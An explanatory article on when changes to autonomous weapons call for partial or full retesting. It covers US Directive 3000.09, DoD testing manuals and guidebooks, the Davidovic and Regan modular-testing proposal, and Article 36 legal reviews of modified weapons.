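# When a Change to an Autonomous Weapon Requires Retesting: Triggers for Partial and Full TEVV

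## What modular retesting of an autonomous weapon means

In modular retesting, the people responsible for a weapon respond to a change by repeating only the tests whose earlier results the change may have made unreliable. They continue to rely on the other results. In a whole-system retest, they repeat the full set of tests on the complete weapon, with its operators. To choose between the two, they need triggers, which are conditions, written down in advance, under which a change calls for a stated set of tests. The choice is pressing for autonomous weapons because their software changes often, armed forces take them to places the original testers never considered, and an undetected fault can lead to an attack on the wrong people.

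The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. The definition includes weapons that operators can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). No new text was public by early December, so the 2023 wording still stands.

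Weapons that arguably fit the definition have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. The article also discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that is harder to classify. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous largely because of how its users operate it. If a commander removed that final decision, the Altius would become a different kind of weapon without any change to its software, so rules about retesting must also cover changes in how a weapon is operated.

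### The four parts of TEVV

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose in realistic conditions. A hypothetical example is a drone that searches an area for missile launchers and attacks them.

Testing means running the drone and recording what happens. For example, the team flies it past 200 launchers and it finds 188. Evaluation means working out what the record implies. If all twelve misses were launchers under camouflage netting, a unit whose enemy uses netting should expect the drone to find far fewer than 94 percent. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) explains the other two parts. Verification checks the technology against the specification its future user provided. If the specification required 95 percent, the drone fails. Validation checks whether the specification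 itself will meet the user's goals. A drone could find 99 percent of launchers in the open and be of little use against an enemy who keeps them in barns. Regan and Davidovic add that these steps are not strictly separate and that terminology varies.

These results apply to one exact version of the drone, including its data, settings and approved uses, which is called the baseline. The drone's operating envelope is the set of places, conditions, targets and uses for which it has passed its tests and been approved. A change to the baseline or the operating envelope raises the question of whether the drone needs retesting.

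### What is inside the weapon, and how testers examine it

Much of the difficulty comes from machine-learning models. In ordinary programming, a person writes the procedure that the computer follows. In machine learning, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, the model learns a procedure from a large number of examples (the training data) and is corrected when its output is wrong. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of weights, which generally have no straightforward meaning to an engineer. Retraining repeats the process, usually with new examples, and produces new weights, so the model's outputs can change even when the surrounding code stays the same.

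The drone has six main parts, and most autonomous weapons have something like them.

| Part | What it does | A change it might undergo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Gather images, heat readings or radar returns | A replacement camera with a different lens |
| Detection model | Labels objects in the images and gives each label a confidence score | Retraining on pictures taken in snow |
| Tracker | Links detections over time, so that one moving vehicle stays one object | A longer wait before it drops a vehicle hidden by trees |
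| Engagement logic | Applies the rules for choosing a target and attacking it | A lower confidence score for permitting an attack |
| Safety interlocks | Block an attack outside the permitted area or time, or after an abort order | A new format for the boundary file |
| Operator display | Shows the drone's findings and lets a supervisor intervene | A redesigned warning symbol |

In this drone, only the detection model comes from machine learning, and the rest is equipment and conventional code. The Department of Defense holds that standard software testing methods apply to artificial intelligence made of human-written rules, and that applying findings about a component to the whole system poses no unique challenge there, but it makes neither claim about learned models.

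Testers can examine the drone at several levels. Regan and Davidovic list four, from a proposal by the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's office for artificial intelligence: tests of the algorithm, of the integrated system, of the human and machine together, and of the weapon in operation, with real users in real scenarios. Each level can expose faults that the others miss. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's detection model. They can test the model alone by running thousands of stored images through it in an afternoon and counting the errors. An integrated test can expose a problem that those images will not reveal, such as the new model taking slightly longer to process each frame, so that the tracker starts to lose fast vehicles. If the new model also gives generally higher confidence scores, supervisors may stop questioning its labels, and only a test with people at the display is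 likely to detect that. An operational trial adds weather, fatigue, radio trouble and an opposing force that is trying to fool the drone.

The resources needed rise steeply across the levels, from some computing time to a test range, aircraft, crews and weeks of preparation. The Pentagon's guidebooks cover developmental testing, which accompanies engineering, while its separate *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives the procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Because there are six parts and four levels, a partial retest can be anything from a rerun of stored images to nearly the full campaign.

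### Davidovic and Regan's proposal

In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, and Milton Regan, who teaches law at Georgetown, make the case for choosing within that range by rule. They start from *jus ante bellum*, the branch of just war thinking about how a state may prepare for war, and argue that a state which fields AI-enabled weapons without rigorous testing makes unjust wars, and unjust killing within wars, more likely. They conclude that testing should continue throughout a weapon's life cycle and be "modular and principled".

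Their recommendations spell out the second demand, which is for clear rules on which changes to a weapon's application, use, context or training data trigger new TEVV. The rules should show when one or more components need to go through part of the TEVV process again, and when the weapon needs to repeat the entire process. They use "modular" to mean that some changes require only partial retesting.

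In modular retesting, a module is a part of the testing, which need not correspond to a part of the weapon. Davidovic and Regan would want tests repeated when the drone moves from desert to forest, even though none of its components change, because an object-recognition model may work well in one climate and badly in another for reasons nobody anticipated. Redesigning a warning symbol does change a component. The results of tests on stored images would still hold after that change, but the results of tests with human supervisors might not.

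They also offer a choice only between some testing and full testing. They write that updating a weapon, or sending it somewhere new, calls for "at least some new testing and evaluation". Taken literally, this means that even the smallest update needs testing. A workable set of rules would probably need to exempt some updates, at least those as minor as correcting the spelling in a menu.

The proposal is best read as a specification for rules that others still have to write. It sets no threshold for how much new training data matters or how different a forest must be from a desert, and it acknowledges that someone has to define a "new" environment before anyone can act on the idea.

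Regan and Davidovic's May 2023 article in *Frontiers in Big Data* addresses the same boundary, starting from changes in the weapon itself. As a weapon's parameters change in response to its surroundings, they write, somebody must determine when the changes have effectively produced a new weapon that requires a new TEVV, and when only one or more components need one. This is hardest for what they call open or dynamic systems, in which the model keeps learning from the data it meets in use. Each updated model might in a sense be a new weapon. A developer can hold back an ordinary update until testing is complete, but a model that learns in the field has already changed by the time anyone asks whether it needs retesting. The rule for such a weapon therefore has to state in advance how much change requires retesting.

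Davidovic and Regan also make much of the case against their own idea. In the challenges they list before their recommendations, they say that it is hard to identify the right "unit of analysis" for a test, and they give three reasons. First, the same algorithm can serve several weapons. An object-recognition algorithm might steer a tank in one application and help choose targets in another. Second, one algorithm's output can be another's input, as when the recognition algorithm feeds a second one that presents courses of action to a commander. Third, performance depends on the people involved, which may mean testing with operators with different kinds of training.

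Each of these reasons complicates partial retesting. Suppose the tank programme retrains the shared recognition algorithm to spot ditches better, and tests it for driving. The missile programme receives the same update. Its staff didn't ask for a change and may see only a new version number, but a different model now chooses their weapon's targets. A retesting trigger attached to each weapon would require the missile to be retested, whereas one attached to the algorithm would treat the update as already tested. The supply chain adds to the risk because, according to the paper, AI-enabled weapons tend to be assembled from components from many sources, many of them private companies, and the data for testing all the components is hard to gather.

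They propose testing the chain of algorithms in various configurations of systems and people, because testing one algorithm at a time may be neither possible nor desirable. This approach is compatible with modular testing only if testers follow the effects of a change beyond the part that changed, wherever they lead. If the drone's detector were retrained, for example, testers would also need to retest the tracker, the engagement logic and the display.

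### Three retesting policies

The simplest policy is to retest everything after every change. Nobody then has to predict what a change will affect, which removes the risk of predicting it wrongly, but full retesting is slow. If a full campaign takes ten weeks and the developers release an update every four, two newer versions will be waiting when the testers approve the first. The testers can bundle updates, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure, or they can leave troops with an old version with known faults. Such delays are hard to reconcile with DoDD 3000.09, which requires officials who approve certain autonomous weapons for fielding to verify first that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

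Even a full retest does not cover everything a weapon might do. The Department of Defense says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their output can be sensitive to small changes in input and depends in complex ways on the training data. A full retest therefore repeats the whole planned test set, but that set is only a sample of the situations the weapon may meet, and repeating it will not expose faults that lie outside it. The policy also applies only to changes that someone makes and reports, so it does not apply when the enemy starts building better decoys.

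A rule that requires ten weeks of trials for a one-line fix also gives people under pressure a strong reason to avoid calling the fix a change. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, developers of military AI have frequently sidelined TEVV or cut it short to save time.

Retesting only the affected parts is faster, but it takes ongoing work to keep an exact record of the baseline, trace what each change could affect, and store earlier results in a reusable form. A single overall score from the original trials does not help, because it does not show which evidence is no longer valid. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a process that suits modular retesting, in which testers break down the mission and the system, test iteratively, and build up the evidence piece by piece.

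This policy can miss effects outside the traced area, and even a small chance of missing one per update becomes substantial over many updates if nobody tests the whole system again. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of disturbing something that the testers did not think to retest, and that the updates are independent. After 24 updates, the chance that the testers have missed at least one such disturbance is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and nobody seems to know the true figure for a real weapon.

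The third policy is to retest on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. This is easy to budget for, and ranges and crews can plan around it. It can also catch changes that the other two policies tend to miss because they don't come from an update, such as worn sensors, new enemy tactics, or a civilian population that has moved. But an update installed on a random date will be in use for six months on average before the annual test, and one installed the day after a test will be in use for almost a year. The test also costs the same in years when little has changed.

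An organisation can mix these policies, and probably should if the weapon is updated often. It might retest the affected parts after each update and the whole weapon after every twelfth update. In the example above, this lowers the chance of an undetected disturbance just before the full retest to about 22 percent, assuming optimistically that each full retest finds everything the partial retests missed. For a weapon updated once every two years, retesting everything each time is probably cheaper than maintaining the records and staff needed for selective retesting.

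### Modular testing and modular design

Modular retesting means deciding which test results to renew after a change. In defence engineering, "modular" also describes a design that builds the weapon from parts connected through defined interfaces, so that a new camera or tracker can replace the old one without a rebuild. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook includes this kind of open system architecture among the practices that support testing, along with code isolation, which separates critical software from noncritical software.

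Good design can make it easier to decide what to retest. If the safety interlocks run as separate code and a new display has no way to alter them, testers have a reason to keep the old interlock results. They have a stronger reason if each part also has an interface contract, a written statement of what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

Modules that can be replaced separately can still affect one another's behavior. The drone's new detection model may use the same interface and label format as the old one but make different mistakes, which then affect the tracker and the engagement logic. A weapon without a modular design can also be partially retested. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands, there is no separate tracker to test, and any retraining calls the whole network's test results into question. A change to the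 supervisors' training course, however, would leave those results valid and require only new trials with people.

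## What United States rules require after a change

The Pentagon introduced a rule for partial retesting of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 in 2012, about a decade before Davidovic and Regan asked for one, and reworded it in 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains two triggers. One determines which tests the weapon's owners must repeat after a change, and the other determines whether senior officials must approve the weapon again. If engineers gave the drone from the previous section a slightly faster tracker, they would have to run new tests but probably wouldn't need a new approval. If commanders wanted it to target fuel trucks as well as missile launchers, they would probably need both.

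### What testers must repeat

The retesting rule, section 3.c, applies after initial operational test and evaluation, the first full trial of a weapon by ordinary military users. Any later change to the weapon must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation, testing and evaluation to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use the department's best methods, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and must look for new operating states.

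The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For the drone, the simplest such variable is its current mode. Suppose it has five modes, connected like this:

```
Transit ──> Search <──> Track ──> Attack
   │           │          │          │
   └───────────┴──────────┴──────────┴──> Return
```

The drone flies to its permitted area, searches, follows anything its detection model labels as a launcher, and attacks if the engagement logic allows it. It resumes searching if the tracker loses the target, and it can turn for home from any mode. The state transition matrix is a table of which states the system can pass between. For this drone, it holds the same information as the diagram:

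| From | To transit | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transit | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| Search | no | – | yes | no | yes |
| Track | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Attack | no | no | no | – | yes |
| Return | no | no | no | no | – |

If engineers change the search pattern from parallel lanes to a spiral, search becomes a revised state, and the drone needs "appropriate and tailored" additional tests to characterise its behaviour in that state. The matrix has not changed, so nothing in the rule indicates that a full retest is needed.

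Now suppose they let the drone attack directly from the search state, because launchers keep driving off while it tracks them. The drone has no new state, but one cell of the matrix changes from no to yes. Under the directive, such a change "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E". This seems sensible, since the change removes the seconds a supervisor had to notice an error. Correcting a spelling in a menu changes neither the states nor the matrix, and would need only an appropriate check that the safety features still work.

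This is broadly the kind of rule that Davidovic and Regan wanted, but it does not clearly separate partial from full retesting. A new state is useless unless the weapon can enter it, so adding one always adds a yes to the matrix. Read literally, the directive therefore raises the possibility of a whole-system test whenever a state is added. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees operational testing, chooses between partial and full retesting, and the directive gives no criteria for that choice.

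The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the states. If the drone's state vector records the mode, whether the radio link works and whether satellite navigation works, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states and the matrix has 400 cells. With the mode and ten yes-or-no variables, there are 5,120 states and about 26 million cells, and many small edits to the code would alter at least one cell. A programme that describes its weapon coarsely will find fewer new states than one that describes the same weapon in detail, so it may do less testing.

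Section 3.d also requires the military department or agency that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring in service, to identify when a change in the design or operational environment calls for more testing. Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A move from desert to forest would fall under these clauses even if the drone's code and states stayed the same. The directive sets no threshold for how different the new environment must be to require more testing.

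The directive may leave a gap early in a weapon's life. It counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operational use, which may happen before its initial operational test. Section 3.c would not yet apply to updates made between fielding and that test, although the monitoring duty in section 3.d does not depend on that test having taken place.

### Why the rule fits learned models poorly

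The directive accounts for retraining by requiring tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". But its method for sorting changes works best for conventional code, in which engineers write out the weapon's modes and the conditions for switching between them.

Suppose engineers retrain the drone's detection model on pictures taken in snow. The drone still has five modes and the same eight permitted transitions, but the new model might label far more civilian lorries as launchers. Say the old model wrongly passed 20 of every 10,000 lorries to the tracker, and the new one passes 90. The matrix cell for search to track is "yes" for both models, because the matrix records only whether the drone can make that transition, not how often or why it does.

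If engineers filled the cells with probabilities instead, the entry for a lorry would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, and the change would be visible. But the directive's definition refers to a system's "ability" to make a transition, which doesn't obviously require probabilities. The probabilities would also differ between a motorway and an empty desert, so each matrix would apply to only one environment. Someone would also have to decide how large a rise counts as a change.

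A tester could reasonably argue that search has become a "revised" state, since the drone now behaves differently in it. This reading would lead to tailored tests of the search mode. But the harm from a mislabelled lorry would come later, during tracking and attack, so the tests would have to extend beyond the state that changed.

None of this exempts retraining from testing. Section 3.c covers any change, and testers must identify "other relevant changes" as well as new states. It is harder to decide how much to test. The general duty is to protect critical safety features, which the directive does not define. If the term means only the interlocks that keep the drone inside its permitted area and stop it after an abort order, the interlocks could all pass their tests while the drone follows 90 lorries instead of 20. If it includes the ability to tell a launcher from a lorry, every retraining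 needs at least a new test of recognition. The second reading better fits the directive's purpose of reducing unintended engagements, but the wording permits either.

### How the 2012 wording differed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already used operating states and the transition matrix, but it was more definite about the tests. It required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works.

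| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software check after a change | A regression test | The "best-available" means and methods |
| What the check must identify | New operating states and changes in the matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
| New or revised state | Integrated testing and evaluation | "Appropriate and tailored" additional testing, as the Director directs |
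| Changed matrix | Possible whole-system test, as the Director directs | The same |
| Monitoring for changes that need tests | No clause | Required |
| Modified version of an approved weapon | No specific clause | New senior review if it differs substantially |

The looser wording lets testers choose the best available method, which could be better than rerunning a fixed set of old test cases, a narrow check on a learned model. But testers could also settle for a quick simulation and call it the best available. The 2023 text extends the Director's discretion, which in 2012 applied only to the whole-system test, to the tailored tests and arguably to the basic check on every change.

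Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the update clarified policy rather than changing it substantially. That may be true of the directive as a whole, but the changes matter more for retesting, because the directive no longer names one test that every software change must pass.

### When senior officials must approve the weapon again

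Unless it belongs to an exempt class, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

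Paragraph 1.2.c(2) requires a new review, at both stages, for a modified version of an approved weapon if two conditions are met. Its algorithms, intended missions, intended operational environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures must "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, and the difference must take it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

The breadth of the first approval therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Adding fuel trucks to the drone's targets would probably require a new review if officials had approved it for attacking missile launchers in open desert, but probably not if they had approved it for attacking military vehicles in any terrain. A programme that expects many updates has a reason to ask for broad approval at the start, when it has the least evidence of how the drone performs across the targets and terrain that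 approval would cover.

Algorithms are probably the hardest of these categories to judge. Retraining on snow pictures can change only the network's weights, leaving its structure and the learning method the same. An engineer might call that the same algorithm, but a tester who saw the drone following different vehicles might disagree.

There seem to be no public precedents. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). According to an earlier official statement, the department had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense, a news site, inferred from this that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver, but it found later Pentagon statements more ambiguous.

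The reference to "modified versions" may also exclude an unmodified weapon used in a substantially different environment, such as a drone tested in the desert and then sent to the Arctic. Another clause probably closes this gap by requiring commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. They would at least have to ask whether the desert tests and the original approval extend to the Arctic.

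The two-stage review suits new hardware better than software updates. For weapons outside the major acquisition programmes, formal development begins at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology, after a preliminary design review. An update that takes four weeks may never have such a review, and the directive does not specify when the first approval would then be due. A programme office that is unsure whether it needs approval can ask the directive's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice.

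### Exemptions and the waiver

The exempt classes are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets;
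- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

These weapons are exempt from senior review but not from retesting. Section 3 applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the department acquired them. When the software of a ship's automatic missile-defence gun changes, the programme may not need senior approval, but it must still check the safety features and test any new operating state as the Director directs.

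A change in how a weapon is used can also end its exemption, even if its code stays the same. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must ensure that anyone who uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt classes has specific approval. A commander who wanted to remove the operator's final decision from a drone like the Altius would first need the senior officials' approval.

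In cases of urgent military need, the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver clause covers the review requirements but does not mention section 3, so a waiver does not by its terms cancel any retesting. The 2012 version did not allow legal review to be waived, and the 2023 version dropped that exception, although a separate clause still requires legal reviews of modified weapons. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces a legislative provision for notification of these waivers.

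### Criteria that each programme writes for itself

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.101, assigns the programme manager the job of turning the directive's general duties into conditions for a particular weapon. The programme manager is the official responsible for developing and supporting the weapon, and their plan for it after deployment must include the criteria that will trigger new operational testing, live-fire testing and performance reports. Live-fire testing examines how well a system withstands attack and how effectively it damages its targets.

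The manual requires much of the information a manager would need to write the criteria, though it does not supply the criteria themselves. The test strategy must identify which measures of performance will need re-evaluation as the weapon evolves, for example because of new sensors, a new data feed or a changed threat. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment. The more detailed test plans must show when, how and how often developers train each model, and which regression and validation tests the training requires. They must also track versions of models and data and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Without those records, a manager could not tell which version an old result belongs to.

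The manual also helps define what counts as a change. Testers must consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it to run on a different platform. If engineers shrink the drone's detection model to fit a cheaper processor, its outputs may change even though nobody retrained it. The same training inputs can also produce different models from one training run to the next. A programme that lost its model file and retrained the model on the same data could not assume that the old test results still applied.

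Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that developers can't tune a model to the test. Testers may also make the set more comprehensive over time, but this makes versions of a model harder to compare. Suppose the old detection model scored 94 percent on 5,000 images, and the new one scores 93 percent on an enlarged set of 6,000. The new model may be worse, or the added images may be harder. Testers would have to run the old model on the enlarged set to find out.

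Once the weapon is in service, test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift, a change in the data the model receives, in good time. They must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if a problem appears. A unit that can restore the drone's previous software has a tested version to use while engineers repair the new one.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model, such as the drone's detection model, on examples labelled with the right answers. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the department plans to add when test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices that achieves a goal, such as flying a route that avoids air defences. If the drone's developers trained its route planner this way, the manual's requirement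 to write trigger criteria would arguably not apply to the planner. It would arguably not apply to a language model that turned a commander's orders into a flight plan either. Section 3 of the directive would still cover both, so the programme would have to test changes to them, but the manual would not provide procedures for those tests.

### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The two guidebooks that the Department of Defense issued in 2025 contain advice for developmental testers. The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, is "not a directive", according to the description of its scope.

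Both favour frequent testing over a few large events. The Department of Defense's February guidebook on AI-enabled systems sets out a move from serial, event-based testing to a data-driven approach that includes continuous validation of learning systems after fielding. Under this approach, it matters less whether an update formally triggers a retest, because testing is already continuing. This works for tests that run on a computer, such as putting stored images through the drone's detection model every night. But a programme can't hold a range trial with aircraft and crews that often, so it still needs triggers for those trials.

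The February guidebook also lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests. Modular retesting depends on such generalisation, because testers reuse a result from version 11 on the assumption that it holds for version 12. With a learned model, they would need evidence that the change did not affect that result.

The September guidebook treats mission evolution and dynamic learning as separate challenges, a distinction that is useful for writing triggers. A trigger based on version numbers would miss an unchanged drone that troops give a new job. It would also miss a drone that changes by learning in service while doing the same job, unless each learned update receives its own number. The guidebook includes continuous testing and post-acceptance testing among its methods, and the department warns there that opaque software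 and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. A forest would be an untested scenario for a drone tested only in the desert.

### The overdue rewrite

Directive 3000.09 was still US policy in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that the June 5 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90 days ended on September 3, but the 2023 wording is still in force.

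One aim of the order was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a June 12 letter to the Defense Secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would mitigate the risks of any revision that compressed testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Changes to the definitions could affect retesting even if section 3 stayed the same. In July, Just Security argued for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. CSIS wants to treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would expand what needs retesting. For example, an update to the software that passes target reports from a satellite to the drone might now count as a change outside the weapon, but section 3.c would apply to it under the CSIS definition because the software would be part of the weapon.

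The manual, which took effect on December 9, 2024, cites the directive as one of its authorities, so a new directive may require changes to the manual too. A programme office should check the current status of both documents before it writes its criteria.

### How much the rules leave open

The directive specifies the kinds of change that matter, such as a new operating state or a substantially different set of targets. It leaves the degree of change to officials, who must interpret terms such as "appropriate", "tailored" and "substantially". Neither the directive nor the manual sets a numerical threshold for retesting, such as a percentage of new training data, a fall in accuracy or a measured difference between two environments, and any figure in the guidebooks would be advisory. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also does not cover specific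 testing protocols for AI.

One number is unlikely to suit every weapon, because a drop of one percentage point in recognition might be tolerable in a system that intercepts missiles over open sea but unacceptable in a drone that searches near villages. The manual could still require each manager to state and justify a number, but it requires only criteria.

Suppose two programmes use the same detection model, and an update adds 4 percent to its training data and lowers its accuracy on stored images by half a point. One manager's criteria require an operational test whenever the training data grows by more than 3 percent, and the other's require one whenever accuracy falls by more than one point. The first weapon goes back to the test range and the second stays in service, although both managers followed their criteria.

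## What weapons law and other states require after a change

A modified weapon may need a new legal review even if it passes every repeated test. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention updates or testing, so its effect on a modified weapon depends largely on what counts as "new".

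### Who must review a weapon

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, finds a narrower duty for all states in the Geneva Conventions, which require them to "ensure respect" for the law of war. That duty would require a review before a weapon enters service, but not while a state is studying or developing it.

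Many members of the protocol seem to ignore Article 36. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries where there is public evidence of reviews. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely find out whether an update led to one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) for states that do conduct reviews. The guide includes in the scope of review existing weapons whose function a modification alters, and weapons modified after passing a review. It cites military regulations from Australia, Belgium, Norway and the United States that already covered modified weapons.

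They also call for a review when a state joins a treaty that may affect a weapon it already has. The weapon has not changed and its test results still hold, but the tests may not have measured what the new treaty prohibits.

### When an update makes a weapon "new"

The Red Cross guide sets no minimum size for a modification that requires a new review of a weapon that has already passed one. Read literally, the guide would require another Article 36 review of the drone after a spelling correction in its menu. The ICRC's factsheet *Legal review of new weapons* is equally broad.

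Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, judged case by case. For example, software that defends a state's own computer networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into enemy networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require one, because the drone would still do the same things.

Buchan quotes the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) as saying that "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Buchan cites this to support the material-change test, but the two standards could lead to different results. For example, a drone modified to burn less fuel can fly farther, which is arguably a change in capability even if it is not a material one.

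Applied to the drone from the earlier sections, the three wordings would probably give these answers on whether a new review is due:

| Change | Red Cross guide | UK wording | Buchan's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter airframe | Yes | Yes, if it extends the range | No |
| Detection model retrained on snow pictures | Yes | Yes, if recognition changes | Only if the change in behaviour is material |
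| Fuel trucks added to the targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks in swarms instead of singly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move from desert to forest | Possibly, as a new way of using the drone | Probably, as a change in use | Depends on how differently the drone performs |

Retraining is the hardest case. According to *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article from the British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, an update that changes how a system selects or engages targets can make the system new. That standard is sensible, but a lawyer can't apply it by reading a description of the update. Engineers might retrain a drone only to improve its recognition in snow, and it would take testing to discover that it now follows far more civilian lorries. Testers therefore need to examine a retrained model before anyone can decide whether it needs a new legal review.

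Wartime updates leave little time for either step. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous targeting systems stop recognising them. The other side needs to update its software, perhaps within hours. The update arguably restores what reviewers already approved, since the targets are still tanks. But a model trained to recognise tyre-covered tanks might also identify a civilian lorry carrying tyres as a target. Reviewers could perhaps approve such updates in advance, provided each version passes a stated set of tests.

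The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* notes that weapons already in service may need a legal review after they are modified in the field. According to Buchan, commanders can conduct these reviews with their legal advisers but may lack the technical knowledge to review AI.

Some lawyers would avoid having to define "new" by continuing the review throughout a weapon's life. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that the traditional method is not sufficient for autonomous weapons and that reviewers need to be more involved in studying and developing them. Australia has since adopted a life-cycle approach. Buchan rejects continuous review because Article 36 covers only new weapons, and a weapon that has not changed materially is not new.

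The two positions are closest on weapons that learn in the field. Suppose the drone updates its own model every night, and each update makes it mistake one more lorry in every 10,000 for a launcher. No single update looks material, but after 70 nights the drone mistakes 90 lorries in every 10,000, up from 20. To apply Buchan's test properly, someone would have to keep measuring the drone's performance and compare it with the version that reviewers approved, not the previous night's version. This would involve much of the work of continuous review, even if lawyers took part only when the total change became large enough.

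### Why a legal review depends on test results

A reviewer cannot judge most autonomous weapons from their design alone. Lawand and colleagues expect reviewers to examine evidence of a weapon's actual performance as well as its technical description, and to attach conditions if the weapon could be lawful only in some situations. Those conditions then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

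Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these findings into a checklist for commanders.

Suppose the reviewer sets a limit of 20 kilometres an hour because errors rose sharply above that speed. Engineers then retrain the vehicle's recognition model, and errors now start to rise at 12. Commanders who observe the old limit could use the vehicle at speeds the reviewer would have forbidden. If retraining instead improved the model, the old limit could be needlessly strict. In either case, the limit needs new evidence, even if the rest of the legal analysis still holds.

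Australia has built this dependence on evidence into its procedure. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), by Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force, describes a "functional review" of the software that performs targeting. Reviewers identify the legal rules that govern each targeting function and obtain data on its performance. They then assess the legal risk in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. Copeland also describes a governance stage, in which a state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in use. Australia's revised guide includes the functional review, which its forces planned to trial over one to two years from March 2024.

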